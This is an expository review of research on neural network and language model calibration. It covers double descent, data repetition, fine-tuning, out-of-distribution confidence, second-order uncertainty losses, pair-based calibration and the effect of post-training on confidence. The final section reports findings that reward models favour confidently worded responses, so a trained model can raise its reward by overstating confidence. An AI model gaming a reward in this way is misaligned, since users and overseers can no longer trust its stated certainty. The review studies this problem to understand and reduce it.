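In the classical account of overfitting, test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many modern models, it falls again as more parameters are added, a pattern called double descent. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. The degree-9 polynomial fitted to ten points is at this threshold. Only one such curve passes through all ten points, even if it swings wildly between them. A model with more parameters can fit the points in many ways, and training often finds a smoother curve.

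In *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) derived how calibration changes around the interpolation threshold, which in their model is the point where the training data become separable. The model is a two-layer network with fixed random weights in the first layer, so only the second layer learns, by logistic regression. It is simple enough to analyze exactly when the network and the dataset are both very large. In their main example, the labels are so noisy that even someone who knew the true probabilities would mispredict about 33% of them.

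With almost no penalty on the weights, the network was overconfident at every size, and most of all at the threshold. There, when it assigned a probability of 75%, the true probability averaged 50%, so its confidence was uninformative. Adding parameters beyond the threshold improved its calibration without any more data.

The penalty on the weights also affected calibration. When Clarté and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest error rate, the peak in test error disappeared, but the network remained overconfident and its calibration still showed a peak. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this. The penalty that gave the lowest log loss on new data produced better calibration, and the network went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence levels after training, removed the peak and reduced the calibration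 error to around 0.1%.

These results explain why size alone is a poor predictor of overconfidence, but the model differs greatly from a real network. Its inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, and its first layer is never trained.

### Language models that reread their training text

A language model that sees each passage only once has little opportunity to memorise, so its loss on training text stays close to its loss on unseen text. Given the results with fresh images, we would expect such a model to be well calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly.

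Repeating training data can undo this. Good text is becoming scarce relative to computing power, so developers have a reason to reuse it. A few passes appear safe. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating data up to about four times does little harm. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports no overfitting after 4 repetitions but clear overfitting after 128.

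The turning point varies with the model and the data:

- In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), loss on held-out text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes, and larger models reached the minimum sooner.
- In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation*, which used about a fortieth of the text usually recommended for a model of that size, the minimum came at pass 16 of 100.
- In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), two small models trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached it after about five passes. By pass 32 their loss had risen by 2.7 to 2.8 nats, which means that the typical probability they gave to the actual next token had fallen to about a fifteenth of its best value.

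A model's loss can rise without the model getting worse at choosing answers. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. Once it began to overfit, it gave lower probabilities to both the right and the wrong options in multiple-choice tests, but the wrong options lost more, so the gap kept widening. This resembles the ResNet whose log loss rose while its error rate fell. Ni and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation rather than a measured result, that the model had become too confident about certain stretches of text.

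### Fine-tuning on small datasets

The danger is greater in fine-tuning, where developers adapt a model to a particular task, often with a few thousand examples. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on several question-answering datasets. The table gives their results for standard fine-tuning, in order of dataset size.

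| Dataset | Training examples | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 9.9% | 9.5% |

In every row the calibration error is close to the error rate, as it was for the image network that had memorised its 10,000 images. If all the miscalibration is overconfidence, average confidence was between 96% and nearly 100% on every dataset. ECE falls as the datasets grow, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, so the fairest comparison is between the two WinoGrande rows, which use the same task with different amounts of training data.

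Wang and colleagues also found that the overconfidence came mainly from questions the model could already answer. When they fine-tuned it only on those, accuracy on OpenBookQA stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising until even the wrong answers had an average confidence above 85%. When they used only questions the model could not already answer, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77). This fits the separable-data mechanism, because a model that starts with the right answers can lower its loss only by raising its confidence in them. Yet removing a quarter of the questions the model could already answer improved calibration on ARC-Challenge and worsened it on OpenBookQA, so the mix of training questions can't fully explain the overconfidence.

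As with the corrupted photographs, overconfidence was worse on unfamiliar material. When the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA answered psychology questions from another test, its accuracy fell from 85% to 73% and its ECE rose from 11% to 23%, which suggests that its average confidence stayed at about 96% or 97%. Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading ones. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have contributed some of the overconfidence.

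Developers may still choose to overfit, because it can make a model more accurate. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, an open base model, on worked solutions to problems. With the number of training updates fixed, the model reached 17% accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions after one pass over 51,200 solutions, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reports gains up to the fifth or sixth pass and suggests that some overfitting may help with long chains of reasoning.

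Much of the gain for Olmo3-7B may have come from learning to finish its answers. It finished only 24% of them after a single pass, compared with about 89% after 32. More repetition did not always help. The accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128.

As the number of passes increased, Olmo3-7B's log loss on held-out solutions rose while the entropy of its predictions fell. Its next-token predictions therefore became more confident as they got worse. These measurements cover only single tokens in other models' solutions, and do not show how well the model's confidence in a final answer matched its accuracy.

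## What can training error teach a model about cases it has never seen?

Training adjusts a model only in response to its errors on the training examples. For inputs unlike any of these, the loss doesn't determine the output, which depends instead on how the model's architecture extends the patterns it has fitted. One common design extends them in a way that makes predictions increasingly confident. A model could account for this if it also estimated how much evidence supported each probability, but the usual losses don't train it to do this.

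### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

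The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network is a linear function of its input. The on-off patterns therefore divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left, and eventually it reaches a region that it never leaves. There, the lead of the top class k over any other class l is

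gap = α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

where the v's and a's are constants for that region. The network converts these gaps into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−gap))

Every gap grows in proportion to α, so the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1. Growing weights had the same effect in logistic regression, but here the weights are fixed and the input grows. The proof requires that no two classes have the same slope v in the region, and Hein and colleagues think a trained network would hardly ever violate this condition.

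Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. It divides every gap between class scores by the same constant, so the network reaches the same confidence, only further from the training data. Log loss isn't the cause either. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which are trained with the same loss but whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps approach zero, so the class scores become nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

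Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test whether the theorem mattered in practice, Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until a network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and about 8 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they brought the pixel values back into the permitted range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. The CIFAR-10 network had been trained only on animals and vehicles, but its average confidence on photographs of house numbers was 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images.

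The researchers then added noise images to the training data and penalised the network for confidence on them, including on the most confidently classified variant they could find near each one. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, its confidence stayed at 76%. The extra training helped with images that looked nothing like the originals, but not with unfamiliar objects in familiar-looking photographs. The network also still reached 99.9% confidence on noise images when they were scaled up far enough, as the theorem requires.

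Changing the architecture can remove the guarantee that confidence becomes arbitrarily high far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra output class and proves that it prevents this. In ReLU networks, the extra class outweighs all the original ones far from the data. Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear and their inputs are tokens from a fixed list.

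### Shifted data

In practice, inputs are more likely to drift than to be infinitely far away. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of estimating uncertainty as the test data moved gradually away from the training data. They corrupted photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. In a set of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones to imitate categories that come and go over time.

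Every method gave worse uncertainty estimates as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number to held-out data from the original source, worked well on clean photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption increased. On the shifted advertising data, it had a worse Brier score than no adjustment. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best in most of the tests. Small experiments were a poor guide to large ones, as the method that did best on shifted handwritten digits was hard to get working on ImageNet.

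These were 2019 models, but later ones have the same weakness. Minderer and colleagues found it with corrupted photographs, and Wang and colleagues found it with questions on an unfamiliar subject. A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because its expected value is an average over one distribution of cases. Many models can have nearly the same low loss on clean photographs but make different predictions for blurred ones.

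### Two coins with the same forecast

A model would need some record of how much evidence supports its forecast to be suitably cautious about an unfamiliar input. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses, and another has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000. Both get a forecast of 50%, so the loss on the next toss is the same, but there is much more uncertainty about the first coin's bias. If every bias was considered equally likely before the tosses, the range with a 95% chance of containing the true probability of heads is 9% to 91% for the first coin and 49% to 51% for the second.

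A second-order learner is meant to express this difference by outputting a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. For the first coin it would output a broad distribution centred on 50%, and for the second a narrow one with the same centre. The spread represents epistemic uncertainty. Several research groups have built classifiers that output such a distribution for every input, and trained them in the usual way, by minimising a loss. Each training example has only one recorded answer, so the loss has to compare a whole distribution Q with a single outcome y.

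Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that the losses then in use do not encourage an honest spread. The simplest of these takes an ordinary loss ℓ and averages it over the distribution:

L₂(Q, y) = E[ℓ(θ, y)], with θ drawn from Q

With the Brier score, this splits into two parts, where θ̄ is the mean of Q:

L₂(Q, y) = (θ̄ − y)² + Var(θ)

The first part is the Brier score of the average forecast, and the second is the spread. A learner can therefore always lower its loss by reporting no spread. For the coin with two tosses, the honest belief has a variance of 0.05 and a loss of 0.30, while claiming to be certain that the coin is fair has a loss of 0.25. Log loss has the same defect because it is also convex, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the average of several forecasts is no higher than their average loss. A learner gets the lowest training loss by being certain that the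 true probability equals the observed frequency, whether it has seen two tosses or ten thousand.

Bengs and colleagues set two requirements for a suitable loss. First, as the tosses accumulate, the uncertainty in the loss-minimising belief should never rise on average and should fall at some point. Second, with unlimited tosses, the belief should converge on the true probability. The averaged loss fails the first requirement because the uncertainty is zero from the start and so cannot fall.

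Published methods try to prevent this collapse with a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution U, which treats all biases as equally likely:

L₂(Q, y) = E[ℓ(θ, y)] + λ KL(Q, U)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bengs and colleagues prove that the first requirement fails if λ is below one threshold, and the second fails if λ is above another. They leave open whether there are values in between to which neither result applies.

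The two coins suggest that λ has no good value, because each coin needs a different one. The belief that minimises this loss is proportional to e^(−average loss at θ / λ). With the Brier score and equal numbers of heads and tails, that is a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of roughly √(λ/2), however many tosses there were. Setting λ to 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.21, close to the correct value of 0.22 after two tosses. Setting it to 0.00005 gives 0.005, which is correct after ten thousand. In ordinary Bayesian inference the prior counts once and the data gradually outweigh it, but here the penalty applies again to every training example.

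In their simulations, λ affected the learner's uncertainty far more than the coin's bias did. After 100,000 tosses of either a fair coin or one that landed heads 5% of the time, the learner had about 1.6 bits of uncertainty when λ was 0.1 and about 4.9 bits when λ was 10. But the simulated beliefs narrowed steadily with more tosses, at a rate consistent with applying the penalty once to the whole dataset rather than once per toss. The simulations therefore illustrate the arbitrariness of λ better than they illustrate the theorem. Bengs and colleagues point out that λ could shrink as the data grow, but the learner's uncertainty would then depend on a schedule imposed from outside.

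### Could a different loss work?

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the question from the existing losses to all possible ones. Suppose a learner's real belief is Q but it reports R. It expects the outcome to arise in two steps, with a probability θ drawn from Q and then an outcome y drawn with that probability. Its expected loss is

S(R, Q) = E[L₂(R, y)]

As with ordinary scoring rules, the loss is strictly proper if S(R, Q) is lowest only when R = Q. The paper concludes that there seems to be no such loss for second-order forecasts.

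For a coin, this follows quickly from the definition. Written out, the expected loss is

S(R, Q) = θ̄ L₂(R, heads) + (1 − θ̄) L₂(R, tails)

and the learner's belief enters only through its mean. Imagine that one learner is sure a coin is fair. Another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails, and thinks these equally likely. Both expect heads half the time, so any given report has the same expected loss for both of them. The best report for one is also the best for the other, and no formula for L₂ can make honesty the only best choice for both.

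This argument does not rule out losses that are merely proper, meaning that an honest report is among the best choices but need not be the only one. The Brier score of the average forecast is such a loss, and it ignores the spread. Bengs and colleagues also state theorems that rule out proper losses under conditions on how the loss treats peaked and flat distributions. One of these theorems is too strong as worded, because with two outcomes the Brier score of the average forecast meets its conditions and is still proper. The practical conclusion still holds, since a loss that ignores the spread does not reward a learner for reporting it accurately.

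Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that the underlying probabilities are never observed. The learner gives a distribution over probabilities, but the loss compares it with an outcome. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, starting from a prior that will affect how much uncertainty the learner reports.

### Two answers to the same question

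The impossibility argument assumes that the loss scores one toss at a time. Two tosses of the same coin carry more information. If a coin is known to be fair, the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it is two-headed or two-tailed with equal chance, the probability is 0.5, because the first toss settles the second. In general,

P(two heads) = E[θ²] = θ̄² + Var(θ)

so a forecast for pairs reveals the spread that a forecast for single tosses hides.

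| Belief about the coin | P(heads) | P(two heads) | P(heads) after seeing one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses | 50% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| One head in two tosses | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Bent, never tossed | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Log loss on pairs of flips can distinguish these beliefs. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and each coin drawn is flipped twice. A learner that treats every coin as fair gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of 25%, so its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. A learner that gives 50% to two heads and 50% to two tails has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

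Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They collect two independent answers to each question and train a model to predict the first, then the second with the first in view. They compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. If the model already has the right probabilities, the peek doesn't help. If it doesn't, the first answer improves its prediction of the second, and the size of the improvement measures what it was missing. For the coin,

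Var(θ) = P(heads) × [P(heads after seeing one head) − P(heads)]

This gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the two-headed or two-tailed one.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs if and only if it is second-order calibrated. Second-order calibration means that, among cases the model cannot distinguish, its forecast matches the average of the true probabilities and its estimated variance matches their variance. Log loss on pairs is an ordinary proper loss, so the earlier reasons to expect calibration from low loss apply here too. The result also limits how wrong the model can be. If it forecasts 50% for a set of coins, each with an estimated variance of at most 0.0001, at least 95% of those coins must have a true probability within about 4.5 points of 50%.

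They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each label. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should equal the model's squared error in predicting those shares. The researchers also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. SNGP, in the last row, is a network design meant to measure how far an input is from the training data.

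| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The evidential network, one of the second-order learners that Bengs and colleagues criticise, gave an estimate that was far too low. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, while its estimate stayed the same. The networks trained on pairs gave much closer estimates, with little or no loss of accuracy.

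In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", with true answers that varied in style and content. A low probability for one answer might mean that the model hadn't learned the digit, or only that there were many other true things to say. Comparing the answer's probability before and after the model sees it as a first answer distinguishes these cases. The model had not learned the 2,506th digit, and the statement that this digit was six became about 3.5 times as probable after the model had seen the same statement as a first answer.

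The ratio of the first probability to the second, here 0.29, serves as a confidence score. For a calibrated model, the rate of false statements is at most 1 minus the average score. The measured rate was usually a little below that limit, and filtering by the score removed false statements at least as well as the other methods tested. But the model was not perfectly calibrated on pairs. Some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers scored 10,000 or more.

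Pair prediction gets around the impossibility result by using different data. The variance it estimates is narrower than a learner's total ignorance, because it measures only how much the truth differs among cases that the model treats alike. A model can learn that variance well from two tosses each of many coins, but two tosses of a single coin give it only one pair, and nothing in the method prevents overfitting. Johnson and colleagues had this problem with their small image dataset, where some estimated variances were negative until they added a penalty to prevent it.

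### More than two answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at X-rays and predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans with that forecast may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half a bone that doesn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. If one doctor judges each scan, the opinions split evenly in both situations. If two doctors judge each scan independently, they disagree half the time when the scans are ambiguous and never when the scans are clear.

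We can also measure mixtures of the two situations. Ahdritz and colleagues score the uncertainty of a probability p as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty. Averaged over the scans, the part due to real ambiguity is twice the rate at which the doctors disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the scans, ambiguity accounts for 0.4 of a total of 1. The remaining 0.6 comes from the model's failure to distinguish scans that differ, and a better model could reduce it.

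Pairs of outcomes reveal only the mean and variance of the true probabilities. For example, one bent coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely, while another's is either 21% or 79%, each equally likely. Both coins have a one-in-three chance of giving two heads in two tosses and a one-in-four chance of giving three in three. The chances first differ at four tosses, where the probability of all heads is 20.0% for the first coin and 19.4% for the second.

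With more answers per case, a model can learn more of the distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the distribution it predicts matches the actual distribution of true probabilities among the cases that get the same prediction. They prove, without assumptions about how the data were produced, that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is correct on average over those cases. A model calibrated on sets of k answers comes within (number of classes)/(2√k) of this ideal. This bound shrinks slowly as k grows, so a yes-or-no question takes 100 answers per case to guarantee that the predicted probabilities are within an average of 5 points of the true ones. The number of cases needed can also grow steeply with k when there are many classes.

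Their method can start from an ordinary classifier. They trained one on CIFAR-10, grouped images that received similar predictions, and used half of CIFAR-10H to learn how people's answers varied within each group. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as they used more answers per image, and there was a clear gain from using more than two. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight crops, though people recognised them easily. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that annotators had disagreed about.

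All of this requires at least two independent answers to the same input. Developers can ask several experts, or sample repeatedly from a large model when training a smaller one to imitate it. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of answers for fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller. But many questions can have only one answer. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of a health outcome, which happens once per patient. They show that the limitation is inherent. If a model can't tell the cases in a group apart, no one can determine from single outcomes whether they differ by chance or because of something the model doesn't know.

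Repeated answers also don't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because both kinds of calibration are averages over the population that supplied the answers. In Young's example of two locations, a second label for each case at the first location would confirm that the labels there are coin flips, but it would provide no information about the hidden flip at the second.

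## What happens to confidence when a model is trained on rewards?

Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer is right, which is why base models tend to be calibrated. But chatbots also go through post-training, much of which rewards responses that people like or that a checker finds correct. A model maximises such a reward by always giving the response most likely to succeed, even if another is almost as likely, so its probabilities no longer show how likely that response is to succeed.

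### From matching probabilities to maximising rewards

Suppose a model is given many questions that it can't tell apart, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is right on 60% of them and B on 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model answers A in 60% of samples, so its confidence in A, measured by sampling, equals the share of questions on which A is right.

Now suppose that training gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

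J(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Every increase in q raises the reward, so the best policy is to say A every time. Sampling-based confidence then becomes 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. When the model said A in 60% of samples, a single sample was right with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, so accuracy has risen to 60%. But the samples no longer reflect the 40% chance that B is right.

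Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a reward of this kind. A policy with the highest expected reward can spread its probability over several correct responses, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they state that it must put all its probability on one. But the reward does not favor keeping alternatives, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that in practice a model can end up with most of its probability on a single output.

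Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which reduces the effect. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original 60:40 split would make the best q about 92%.

Training on human preferences starts with people choosing the better of two responses. In the older method, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ is

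−ln σ(β [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the model's probability for a response, π₀ is the starting model's, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant. As Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong*, this is a log loss for predicting which response people prefer, not for predicting the response itself. The two can give very different probabilities. Suppose people prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, and the starting model also chooses A over B 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when σ(…) equals 0.6. With β at 0.1, this raises the model's odds of A against B from 1.5 to about 86, so it ends up choosing A 99% of the time.

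### Base models and their chat versions

Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were often overconfident when they answered directly. Post-training changes a model's parameters and introduces a chat template, the fixed format that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models in three conditions to separate these two effects: the base model, the post-trained model without the template, and the post-trained model with it. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Confidence was the probability each model gave to each of the four options. The table shows the ECE.

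| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training added 13 points to the average error, and the template added just under 3 more. Accuracy rose by about 4 points with post-training and by 1 more with the template, so the models got better at answering while their probabilities got worse. The effect ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma, which suggests that it depends on each developer's recipe. The comparison can't show which part is responsible, because "post-trained" covers everything the developers did after basic training.

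The researchers also asked the models directly for their confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high". Post-training made calibration worse in both formats, but the base models weren't good at this either. Their ECE for percentages ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, which is unsurprising because log loss doesn't directly reward a model for writing accurate percentages.

### Confidence in "my" answer

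Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the post-trained models a question with an answer already filled in and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They tested all four options for every question, so most of the answers were wrong.

When the same answer was presented as the model's own, average confidence was 18 points higher for percentages and 27 points higher for verbal ratings. A third method, which uses the probability of the word "true" as the measure of confidence, showed a gap of 16 points. The researchers call this effect ownership bias. They also found it on school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without answer options. GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, showed gaps of 8 to 22 points on MMLU.

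The direction is surprising because chatbots are known for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer it has given as one it must have been confident in. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, at least for percentages, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

Their remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence rating. This requires no retraining, and on MMLU it cut ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. It still left a good deal of overconfidence. Only one of the four options is correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers seemed to come from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they seemed to come from the model.

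### Following one model through its training

The makers of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama-3.1-8B, released its intermediate versions, which developers rarely do. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each version the same 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers with at least 95% confidence. The last column is the share of those confident answers that were wrong.

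| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 63 questions | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% |

Most of the new confident answers were right, but the number of confident errors grew proportionally faster. The average entropy of the first token, a measure of how uncertain the model is as it starts to answer, also fell at every stage, from 3.6 to 1.9. Rewards can't explain all of the increase in confident errors, since supervised fine-tuning uses log loss and still quadrupled their number. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training on a single recorded answer per question. But basic training does the same, so that can't be the whole explanation. Overfitting to a smaller dataset is another possibility.

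These figures are better for comparing stages than for judging calibration. Confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer, so a three-token answer at 95% may have a total probability of only 86%. The paper's tables also give three different counts of confident errors (23, 38 and 63) for what appears to be the same Llama base model.

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence during RLVR. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode turned off, on mathematics problems using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model's confidence was high and nearly the same across problems.

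Yet calibration improved by the usual measure. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues argue that ECE falls trivially when accuracy catches up with confidence, so they also report the error for only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. That error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their published formula could never give a value larger than ECE, so they presumably averaged over only the answers in those bins. Their figures for the 2024 AIME are also inconsistent. An average confidence of 98% with the reported accuracy of 42.5% would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but their table gives 0.37, probably because the rise in confidence and the ECE come from different measures of confidence.

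### Supervised training against rewards and preferences

Xie and colleagues, at Amazon, made a more controlled comparison by training three copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on the same data for 1,600 steps each. They used supervised fine-tuning for one copy, GRPO for another and DPO for the third. The data covered seven benchmarks, including reading questions, school mathematics and trivia. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the label it chose. On the others, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and they measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

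| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training removed most of the calibration error (ECE) and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. GRPO and DPO did neither as well. Xie and colleagues conclude that training on rewards and preferences causes overconfidence, but their experiment doesn't quite test this, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning lowered ECE slightly. GRPO's 2.4-point gain in accuracy nearly accounts for its 2.8-point drop in ECE. DPO's ECE fell by 4.6 points, more than its 3.1-point gain in accuracy would explain, but its AUROC got worse.

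The experiment shows that supervised training can repair a model after reinforcement learning. For mathematics and trivia, the researchers had the model write its own solutions, kept the correct ones and trained it on those. On the school mathematics dataset, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions supplied with the dataset cut it to 83.1%. The researchers tested the repaired model on the same seven benchmarks it was trained for, so the results provide little evidence about its calibration elsewhere.

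The repair also helps decide when a model should look something up. The starting model's confidence on trivia questions was nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so raising the threshold for a search from 10% to 90% confidence only increased the share of questions it searched on from 25% to 31%. With the repaired model, adjusting the threshold could vary that share from 2% to 84%. At one setting, the repaired model searched on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain that came from searching every time.

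### Do reward models favour confident wording?

The A-or-B example explains why a model's answers become less varied, but not why it would write "I'm 95% sure". For models trained on preferences, one explanation is the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of benchmark responses, one known to be better than the other, and added a random confidence score to each response. When two copies of a response differed only in the score, reward models consistently favoured the copy with high confidence, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the reward models picked the worse one much more often than before.

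A language model trained against a reward model that favours high stated confidence can raise its reward by claiming more confidence, whether or not its answers improve. Leng and colleagues found that models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave confidence scores near the top of a 0-to-10 scale, while the supervised models they started from used more of the range. They then retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Language models trained against it were better calibrated than those trained on the same prompts with the original reward model, which is good evidence that the reward model's bias contributes to overconfidence.

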